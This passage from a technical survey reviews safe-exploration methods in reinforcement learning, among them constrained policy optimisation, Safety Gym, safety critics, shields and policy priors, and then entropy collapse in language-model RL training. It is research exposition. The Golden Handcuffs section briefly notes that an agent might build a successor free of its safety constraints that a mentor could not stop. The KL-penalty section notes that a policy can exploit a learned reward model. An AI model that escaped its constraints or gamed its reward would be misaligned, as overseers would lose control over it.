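Another option is to shorten the random phase. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot built from about $2,200 of parts and designed to withstand random exploration. Their version of soft actor-critic normally begins with 5,000 random steps. They cut this to 2,000, or about four minutes, to protect the robot, and it learned about as well. This was one robot and one task, but the result suggests that a default taken from simulation can include more random movement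 than a real robot needs.

### A theorem about agents that try everything

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover avoided craters by leaving some places unexplored. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent with a very broad guarantee of success cannot avoid places forever.

The guarantee is called strong asymptotic optimality. It requires that

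V*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Here h is the agent's history so far, V(h) is the future reward it can expect from its own policy, and V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is lenient about past mistakes, because an agent in a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could inside the trap.

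The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or no longer getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't even destroy itself has lost most of its power to act.

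The proof first shows that an agent with the guarantee must try every computable plan infinitely often, as long as opportunities to try it keep arising. Suppose the agent tries some plan only finitely many times, although the opportunities continue. Consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent tries the plan once more, after which the second environment gives maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so it cannot tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, it therefore passes up maximal reward again and again, which breaks the guarantee.

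If each attempt at a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and at most a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. Its chance of surviving infinitely many attempts is zero.

The GLIE schedule described earlier has a similar flaw, because it also requires infinitely many random actions. Suppose one of four actions in a state is fatal, and the agent's greedy choice is always safe. If ε is 1/n on visit n, the chance of surviving N visits is

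(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/12) … (1 − 1/(4N))

An agent's chance of surviving 100 visits is 26%. This falls to 8% for 10,000 visits and 2.6% for a million, and all such agents eventually die. With ε at 1/n² instead, an agent has a 64% chance of surviving forever, but it may stop exploring before it has found the best action.

The theorem sets no time limit on destruction, and it does not cover most practical agents. Epsilon-greedy agents lack the guarantee it requires because they can miss very rare events, and many trained policies stop exploring once training ends. The proof also relies on strange environments in which one more attempt brings permanently high reward. A designer willing to assume that such environments don't occur can build an agent that stops exploring.

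A Bayesian agent, which weighs each possibility by its probability, may stop exploring on its own. In an example from the paper, a familiar action always gives 0.5, while another gives 0 but might start giving 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially thinks there is an even chance that this will ever happen, so trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it puts the chance that the action will ever give 1 below 1% and never tries it again.

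Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers need a more modest goal. They propose an agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The agent leaves exploration to the mentor, so exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

### When early recklessness is cheap

The case for caution is much weaker when researchers can reset the environment at will. It doesn't matter if an Atari agent dies millions of times in training, and avoiding every risk would only slow its learning. Reckless early exploration can even help with safety later. The *Pong* classifier needed so little human time because the agent kept attempting the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, or training agents in simulation to seek out catastrophes.

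Penalties can also stop an agent from learning how to explore. The writer Gwern makes this argument in *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, using the example of Dactyl, a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube. The simulator's physical settings changed from one rollout to the next, so a few seconds of stretching and shaking would have helped the hand learn how it currently moved. But the hand was already holding the cube, and dropping it brought a penalty and ended the rollout.

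Gwern proposes setting all rewards to zero for a fixed period at the start of each rollout and then continuing as usual. The agent would still have a reason to use this period well, because if an early movement gives it information that leads to a higher score later, training makes that movement more likely in future rollouts. Gwern knew of no one who had tested the idea.

The proposal includes the caveat that some errors are irreversible, and that nobody wants a humanoid robot that flails around whenever it starts up. If the rollout simply continues after the free period, dropping a cube still reduces the agent's later reward, so the agent has a reason to hold on. But this protects only things that affect later reward. If breaking a vase normally carries a ten-point penalty at the moment it breaks, there is no penalty for breaking it during the free period.

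Gwern also suggests varying the length of the free period, sometimes to zero, so that the agent has to work out from the lack of reward whether it is in a free period. The agent would take greater risks as it becomes more certain that it is. In a real task with rare rewards, an agent trained this way could easily mistake the start of the task for a free period.

Resetting the environment after free play would remove the problem of the dropped cube, but only simulators allow that, and they have their own limits. Saunders and colleagues consider it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, although safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Lupu and colleagues ran their real robot with ten walking policies that had learned entirely in simulation. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best policy in simulation ranked sixth on the robot.

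A simulator also has to register damage before an agent can learn to avoid it. *OopsieVerse* (2026) adds this to simulated robot tasks and subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the damage. A policy trained from scratch with this penalty put down a plate safely more than 80% of the time. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduced falls during training in simulated robots and leaves hardware tests to future work. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had suggested letting an agent learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world.

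## Penalties, constraints and safe starting policies, 2017 to 2026

If a penalty for damage is subtracted from the reward, someone must decide before training how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the agent will cause the damage anyway, and if it is too large, the agent may learn to do nothing. Since 2017 researchers have tried to avoid this problem by setting a limit on the harm and letting an algorithm find the size of the penalty, or by stopping the agent before a dangerous action takes effect.

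### A price or a limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test tasks, uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed fine, reckless driving is profitable whenever the extra trips earn more than the collisions cost. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it.

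A fixed penalty can be very hard to set well. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost whenever it left a strip narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred very large costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. If a good weight lay between these, finding it would have meant training more robots, and each would have had accidents during training.

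Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the harm in a separate cost signal. The problem becomes

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a rollout under policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit that the user chooses. Most algorithms work with the Lagrangian form of the problem:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

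The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ while the policy is over the cost limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the policy is under the limit.

In the earlier example of the harmful street, the penalty had to grow in proportion to the entropy coefficient α. A multiplier, λ, makes this adjustment automatically. If the limit is one accident per 100 mornings, λ settles at 0.92 when α is 0.2 and at 1.84 when α is 0.4.

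However, the limit applies to an average, so a robot limited to 25 unsafe steps per rollout complies if it spends 39 rollouts safely and all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in danger. Stricter versions limit the probability of a high total cost, the average cost of the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in each state separately.

### Three updates of the multiplier

The usual rule for adjusting the multiplier is

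λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η is a learning rate. Suppose the limit d is 25 unsafe steps per rollout, η is 0.01 and λ starts at zero. Suppose also that each unsafe step gains the robot one point of reward, and that it takes 60 of them per rollout for as long as they pay. Every update then adds 0.01 × (60 − 25), or 0.35.

| Batch of rollouts | Multiplier λ | Net gain from an unsafe step | Multiplier after the update |
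|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | −0.05 | depends on the robot's response |

The robot has no reason to avoid danger until the fourth batch. With 30 rollouts per batch, it has by then taken 5,400 unsafe steps, compared with the 2,250 the limit would have allowed. At a learning rate of 0.001, it would take 29 batches and 52,200 unsafe steps to reach the same point. A real policy also needs time to change, and λ tends to overshoot because it keeps rising in the meantime. Achiam and colleagues tried both learning rates and found that 0.01 worked better, but warned that too high a rate makes the agent overcautious.

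Starting with a high multiplier avoids the free period but can make the agent too cautious. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the agent kept within the limit, but its reward was sometimes much lower. In the example above, where the multiplier could fall by at most 0.25 per update, it would need nearly 4,000 updates to drop from 1,000 to 1.

Training can also become more dangerous after the start. The four-legged robot, trained with a multiplier that started at zero, stayed roughly within its limit at first, mainly because it was too clumsy to get far. Around the 350th update it learned to run, and its safety violations then rose sharply, faster than the multiplier could adjust.

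### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which computes the multiplier from scratch at every update. It searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that keep the estimated cost within d and have an average KL divergence of at most δ from the current policy. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no policy within δ complies, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

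Staying close matters because the estimates come from the old policy's rollouts and become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently. Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact update guarantees

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, so the algorithm multiplies a cost t steps in the future by γ^t. The term ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one.

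The guarantee is weak. In the experiments δ was 0.01 and γ was 0.995, so the last term is about 5,600 ε_C. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so with a limit of 10 the bound is below that maximum only when ε_C is less than about 0.03.

CPO did much better in practice than this bound suggests. It kept costs close to the limit on all the tasks, including collecting apples while avoiding bombs, whereas the ordinary multiplier often corrected too much or too little. This was partly because CPO had a safety margin in most tasks, where a second network predicted the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state and the algorithm counted that probability as an extra cost.

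### Safety Gym

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO on the harder tasks of Safety Gym. The benchmark has three simulated robots: a simple one that slides and turns, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker. Each robot has three tasks, which are to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Each task has two levels of difficulty, making 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes for every rollout, so the robot cannot memorise a safe path.

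Each step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or hitting a moving object, adds 1 to the cost. A rollout has 1,000 steps, and the experiments set a limit of 25 on the average cost per rollout. The table gives the results across all 18 environments, relative to PPO trained without regard to cost. TRPO is an earlier algorithm that, like PPO, limits the size of each update.

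| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods removed about three quarters of the harm during training, but they also lost most of the reward. Some of that loss is acceptable, because the unconstrained robots earned part of their reward by taking dangerous shortcuts. Excessive caution seems to better explain the loss for the four-legged robot, which learned to walk with ordinary PPO but earned practically no reward when a multiplier was added.

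CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every environment, reversing the 2017 ranking. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors that matter more in harder tasks. They also left out the failure predictor that had given CPO its safety margin. They tuned all the methods by hand and ran each only three times per environment, so the gap between CPO and the others may partly reflect the settings they chose.

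The last column of the table is the total cost of a training run divided by the number of steps. Ray and colleagues argue for reporting it alongside the final policy's results because an unsafe step does the same damage whenever it happens. They count every cost, including those within the limit, because collisions that the limit permits are still unsafe. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies evaluate only the reward and cost of the final policy.

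An average over training can still hide a bad start, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps is a cost rate of 0.025. Suppose 10% of a robot's first million steps are unsafe, and 1% of the next nine million. Its overall rate is 0.019, which is within the limit, even though its rate over the first million steps was four times the limit. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run could meet the limit on average and still include 250,000 unsafe steps.

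A constraint also covers only what the cost signal records. In the easier version of the goal task, the robot incurs no cost for hitting a fragile vase in the room. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that someone who cannot write a correct reward may not be able to write a correct cost either. Ray and colleagues reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also suggest that a rule against hitting people would apply across tasks, whereas a reward for assembling one product would be of little use for another. This is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture and did not test it.

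### Critics that overestimate danger

The algorithms in the table have to keep running into danger to learn about it. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) reduced these encounters by having the agent check each action before taking it. A network called the safety critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a fall. Its training deliberately raises the estimates for actions that the current policy favours but that are rare in past experience, so the critic rates unfamiliar actions as more dangerous than the data alone would justify.

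The agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it only if the estimated risk is at most

(1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per rollout. With γ at 0.99, χ at 0.05 and a recent failure rate of 0.02, the threshold is 0.0003. If the action fails the test, the agent draws another, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Whenever recent failures exceed χ, the threshold is negative and no genuine probability can pass, so the agent depends entirely on the critic's ranking of the candidates.

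Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, if the critic overestimates risk enough, the failure probability stays below χ after every update with high probability. But if it overestimates too much, it rejects every action and the agent stops moving. The cap of 100 draws prevents this but breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps and pushing a block without toppling it. It cut the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier safe exploration methods, while earning similar or higher rewards. Even with χ set to zero, there were quite a few failures at first, and the rate fell below the chosen thresholds only after about 500 rollouts. Adding 1,000 examples that people had labelled as safe or unsafe reduced failures in the car task. The hardest task, walking on four legs, needed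 a policy that could already stand.

### Shields

A shield sits between the policy and the environment and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe. For the cyclist, it can block the market street, with its tram tracks, and leave the canal path available, which lowering the temperature could not do. At τ = 5, she then has a 55% chance of taking the main road and a 45% chance of taking the canal path. If the shield detects every dangerous action and always has a safe replacement, there are no accidents at any temperature, from the first morning on.

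That guarantee depends on how accurately the shield identifies dangerous actions. Suppose it fails to block one dangerous attempt in 1,000. At τ = 5 the cyclist attempts the market street on about 27% of mornings, so over 1,000 mornings the shield would reduce the expected number of dangerous rides from 269 to 0.27, assuming its misses are random. If it always fails to block the same dangerous action and that action earns extra reward, the agent will learn to take it.

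The people who blocked dangerous actions in the Atari experiments acted as a shield. For robots, whose actions are usually numbers such as motor forces, a shield can instead change a command to the nearest one it predicts to be safe. Ray and colleagues warn that results can depend on how the designer encodes the actions, because the encoding determines which command is nearest.

A shield must also intervene while there is still a safe way out. Blocking a turn of the steering wheel is useless if the car is already going too fast to stop. Some guarantees depend on an emergency stop being available everywhere. Another option is to give the agent a cautious fallback policy.

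### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain this cautious policy, which they call a prior, from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a second policy explore only while the prior could still take over and finish the rollout within the cost limit. Before each action it checks whether

cost so far + expected future cost if the prior takes over after this action < d

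SOOPER makes its estimate of future cost pessimistic by learning several models of how the world responds to actions and adding a penalty wherever their predictions differ. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 10. If the pessimistic estimate for an action is 12, the total is 22 and the agent may take the action. If the estimate is 16, the total is 26 and the prior takes over.

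The exploring policy trains inside the learned models, where accidents do no harm. A simulated rollout ends when the prior would have to step in, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. The agent therefore gains from avoiding the prior only if it can earn more than that estimate. A bonus for visiting states where the models are uncertain leads it to collect the data they lack.

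Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every rollout, including the first. They also proved that regret grows more slowly than the number of rollouts, so the average loss per rollout goes to zero. The proofs assume that the world responds smoothly to actions, apart from random noise of a standard kind, and that the models' uncertainty estimates are reliable. The most demanding assumption is that the prior's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy from every state, including states the prior would never visit on its own.

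SOOPER satisfied its constraints on five simulated tasks where the prior had trained under slightly different physics. The researchers then ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout and finished with roughly twice the prior's reward.

That result partly answers the objection that a safe prior confines the agent to what it already knows. SOOPER can enter situations that the prior would avoid, as long as the prior could handle them, and the range of permitted situations grows as the models improve. But if the agent can find a better policy only by going through a situation that the prior handles badly, it will keep turning back. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that the prior is safe enough everywhere.

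Training a prior also requires data. For one test, Wendl and colleagues used two million recorded steps from a Safety Gym task. On a real robot, any damage done while collecting such data would be part of the harm caused by exploration, even though measurements of the later training run would not include it.

### Golden Handcuffs

A cost signal requires someone to know in advance what counts as harm, which may not be possible for an agent that can act in very varied environments. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses novelty as the warning sign instead. Its agent is a mathematical ideal that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is a large number.

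Once it has become used to good rewards, such an agent has little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose. Suppose its familiar behaviour is worth 0.9 and a new scheme would be worth 1 if it worked, but has a probability p of bringing −L forever. The scheme is worth trying only if

1 − p(L + 1) > 0.9

If the worst imaginable reward were 0, the agent would accept any risk below 10%. With L at 999, it accepts only risks below 0.01%.

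When the agent's best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a trusted mentor takes over, which could be a person or another policy. With L at 999, the mentor takes over no later than when the agent predicts a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster whatever it does. The agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor to learn from what the mentor does. It never explores for the sake of exploring, so the theorem about agents that try everything and end up destroyed or incapacitated doesn't apply to it.

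Ebtekar and Cohen proved one theorem about capability and one about safety. Under the capability theorem, the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost all steps. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows slightly faster than T^(2/3). This holds if real rewards are never negative and the true environment is among those the agent considers.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. In the proof's schedule, the chance of starting a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), but later handovers last longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, these handovers alone would leave a mentor in control about 93% of the time around step 1,000, 70% around step one million and 26% around step one billion.

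The safety theorem concerns any event E that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

then the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that does not depend on E. The idea behind the proof is that if E has never happened, the agent can't rule out a world in which E brings −L forever. The simpler E is to describe, the more weight it gives to such worlds.

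This covers disasters nobody thought to list, but only if they are simple to describe relative to L. Each extra bit of description doubles the L required. Even if C were zero, an event that takes 100 bits to describe would need an L of more than 10^30. Parts of the capability bound grow with the square of L, so a larger L gives more protection but weakens the guarantee on how fast the agent learns.

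The theorem also doesn't cover disasters that a mentor causes, and mentors may have to take over in situations they would never have got into themselves. The agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it will not reach an achievement that is simple to describe but beyond all the mentors. More adventurous mentors would let it achieve more, but someone would have to establish that they are safe.

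Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested the agent. Nobody could run it exactly as defined, because no computer can calculate its predictions, but they hope neural networks could approximate it. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who later took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

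## Entropy collapse in language-model training, 2022 to 2026

A language model starts reinforcement learning with a policy already learned from text, much as SOOPER starts with a cautious policy from a simulator. Each token is an action, and the policy's entropy is low from the outset. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured 0.37 nats for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*.

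Because the model starts with so little randomness, the usual worry has shifted from excessive exploration to entropy collapse. In entropy collapse, training removes the randomness that remains, so the model keeps giving the same answers and stops finding better ones.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning became a standard part of language-model training after OpenAI used it in 2022 to make its models follow instructions. People ranked the models' responses, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward. Such a network is reliable only for text like the text it trained on, so a policy that drifts too far can earn high scores for bad responses. The usual protection is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

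J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a complete response, r(y) is its reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. Schulman and colleagues proved that the best policy under such a penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under π_ref times exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The best policy's odds of being right are then the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(1/β). If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, a β of 0.5 raises this to 45%, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 99.96%. On a question that the reference policy gets right once in a million attempts, even a β of 0.1 raises the chance only to 2.2%.

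In theory the penalty also preserves variety. Two right answers have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives one right answer word for word scores as well as one that varies among twenty. Training tends towards a single answer, because the right answer the model samples more often also gets more reinforcement.

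### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer, so there is no need for a network that predicts human rankings. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question the model writes a group of responses, and the advantage of response i is

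A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so training makes the tokens in correct responses more likely and those in incorrect responses less likely.

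If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A group contains both right and wrong responses 99% of the time when each response has a 50% chance of being right, but only 8% of the time when that chance is 99%, and less than 1% of the time when it is 0.1%. Randomness therefore matters even for a model that is doing well. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) explains that when a model's responses become too alike, their relative advantages carry less information and training stalls.

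GRPO's original objective includes a KL penalty, but many later systems leave it out, partly because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a network that predicts rankings, and partly because the penalty can limit how much the model improves. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adding the penalty kept entropy stable but made accuracy worse.

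### A law relating accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, entropy fell sharply at the start and then drifted towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The first 800 updates, a third of training, accounted for 94% and 93% respectively.

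They found that one formula fitted all of these runs:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

In the equation R = −a exp(H) + b, R is accuracy on test questions, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy rises linearly as exp(H), the effective number of options, falls. That number can't fall below one, so accuracy can't exceed b − a. For any values of the constants, a model whose entropy starts at 0.4 nats has made 79% of its possible gain in accuracy by the time its entropy reaches 0.1 nats.

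Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms gave the same curve for the same model, which suggests that the formula's constants do not depend on how the algorithm calculates advantages.

A close fit does not establish that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. Jin and colleagues tested this by keeping entropy near its starting value of 0.37 nats throughout training. Accuracy on AIME problems kept rising and ended above that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. The law therefore describes training without entropy control, and its ceiling need not apply when entropy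 is controlled. Cui and colleagues themselves note that studies with other models or training data found different patterns.

### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues also derived how much entropy changes in one update. For a policy that stores a separate score for each action,

change in H ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

where η is the learning rate, A(a) is the advantage of action a, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls when the actions that the policy already favours are also the ones that do well.

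For example, a model may choose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the likely token is right and earns 1, while the other earns 0, the average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is 0.036, and entropy falls by 0.036 times the learning rate. If the unlikely token is right instead, the signs reverse and entropy rises by the same amount. Further updates keep raising entropy until that token becomes the more likely one.

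The tokens to which a pretrained model assigns high probability are usually good ones, so the first case is far more common. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy questions, where the model's confidence was more often justified, than on hard ones.

Entropy falls during GRPO training even though the positive and negative advantages cancel out within each group. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that reinforcing a sufficiently likely response lowers entropy and discouraging one raises it, without assuming a separate score for each action. The effect grows with the response's likelihood, and the model was consistently more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones, so reinforcing the right ones lowered entropy more than discouraging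 the wrong ones raised it.

Jin and colleagues confirmed the direction of both effects. A model that learned only from tokens with an advantage of zero or more ended with an entropy of 0.015 nats, and one that learned only from tokens with an advantage of zero or less ended at 0.88. The two models had almost the same average accuracy on mathematics, 42.3% and 42.7%.

### Restraining a few tokens

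The covariance is spread very unevenly across tokens. In the first step of training a seven-billion-parameter model, the average contribution of a token was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, nearly 1,900 times as much. Cui and colleagues therefore proposed two methods that restrain only a few tokens. Clip-Cov randomly selects about one in 5,000 tokens, drawing only from those with a high covariance, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest covariance and penalises changes in their probabilities. The penalty is measured against the policy that generated the current responses, so it slows the model's changes without tying the model to its starting point.

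They compared both methods with a simpler change from DAPO, a 2025 training recipe. GRPO inherits from PPO a limit on how far a token's probability can change in one round. Once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as when the model sampled it, the update stops pushing it up. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The limit therefore mainly holds back unlikely tokens. DAPO raises it to 1.28, so a token growing at the maximum rate needs 16 rounds to get from 1% to 50% instead of 22.

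The lower limit has the opposite effect because it stops unlikely tokens in wrong responses from disappearing too quickly. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in experiments that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

The table gives Cui and colleagues' average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems.

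| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with DAPO's higher limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The gains were much greater for the larger model. KL-Cov raised that model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 21.8% to 36.8%, though the set has only 30 problems. Cui and colleagues suspect that the larger model had learned more in pretraining that exploration could bring out. DAPO's higher limit helped at first, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) also found that the higher limit prevented a collapse but not a later stall.

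A test by Jin and colleagues raises doubts about whether choosing tokens by covariance matters for accuracy. They ignored the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but chose them at random from those with a positive advantage. Average accuracy was 44.9%, against 45.0% for Clip-Cov. Choosing by covariance did keep more entropy, 0.21 nats instead of 0.06, and gave the model a better chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts.

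### Tokens where a response can fork

Entropy is highest at the few tokens where a response could go in different directions, such as between two ways of starting a proof. *R^3* (2026) describes 2025 work by Shenzhi Wang and colleagues, who called these "forking tokens" and found that updating the model only on them made training more efficient and improved results on new problems. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), the benefit was especially clear in larger models.

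This is plausible because, when the model samples a token with probability π, the gradient on that token's logit is (1 − π) times the advantage. For the same advantage, the gradient is 500 times as large for a token with probability 0.5 as for one with probability 0.999. Leaving out the near-certain tokens therefore removes many small gradients that could add up to noise, but few large ones.

Forking tokens are also where a collapse does the most harm. The average entropy over all tokens could barely change even if a model lost its alternatives at the few tokens where it has a real choice, so the average can hide such a collapse.

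### Why a plain entropy bonus is hard to set

An entropy bonus that works for a game with 18 joystick actions can behave very differently with a language model's 128,000 tokens. Suppose one token at some point in a response has a value of 1 and all the others have a value of 0. The softmax rule gives the best policy under a bonus with weight α, and the table shows how often that policy picks a useless token.

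| Entropy coefficient α | Useless token, per choice | At least one in 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0002% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 0.06 | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.08 | 32% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 100% |

Each useless token is extremely unlikely on its own, but there are so many that together they can outweigh the useful ones. A coefficient of 0.1 would lead to a bad choice 0.009% of the time if there were only two useless actions, but it produces nonsense with a full vocabulary. Halving the coefficient makes the text almost normal.

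The thresholds are lower in real training, because a response gets one reward for all its tokens and a single bad token often barely lowers the score. In GRPO, there is also no advantage signal to oppose the bonus on a question when every response is wrong, because all the advantages are zero.

Cui and colleagues found that entropy-bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. Jin and colleagues found that 0.001 eased the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training. A bonus can also seem safe for a long time. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy under a plain bonus spiked after step 1,500.

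The right size for the entropy bonus also depends on how hard the questions are. *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained the same four-billion-parameter model on easy school problems and on hard competition problems. A larger bonus raised accuracy on the hard problems and lowered it on the easy ones. But at a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped abruptly on both sets and responses became much longer.

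### Five runs of a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a practitioner's attempts to solve this problem with a few GPUs. Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia over several turns, and tried five ways of handling entropy.

| Run | Control of entropy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats in 250 steps |
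| 2 | Large entropy bonus | Entropy exploded and the text became incoherent |
| 3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Entropy did not settle |
| 4 | DAPO's higher limit | The collapse came later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov and DAPO's higher limit | Entropy declined slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats by step 750 |

In the first run, the effective number of options fell from 1.21 to 1.07 per token. The agent's attempts at each question became so alike that they earned similar rewards, and learning stalled. The run still looked healthy because nothing crashed. In the fourth run, entropy stayed stable for long enough that a shorter test would have counted as a success.

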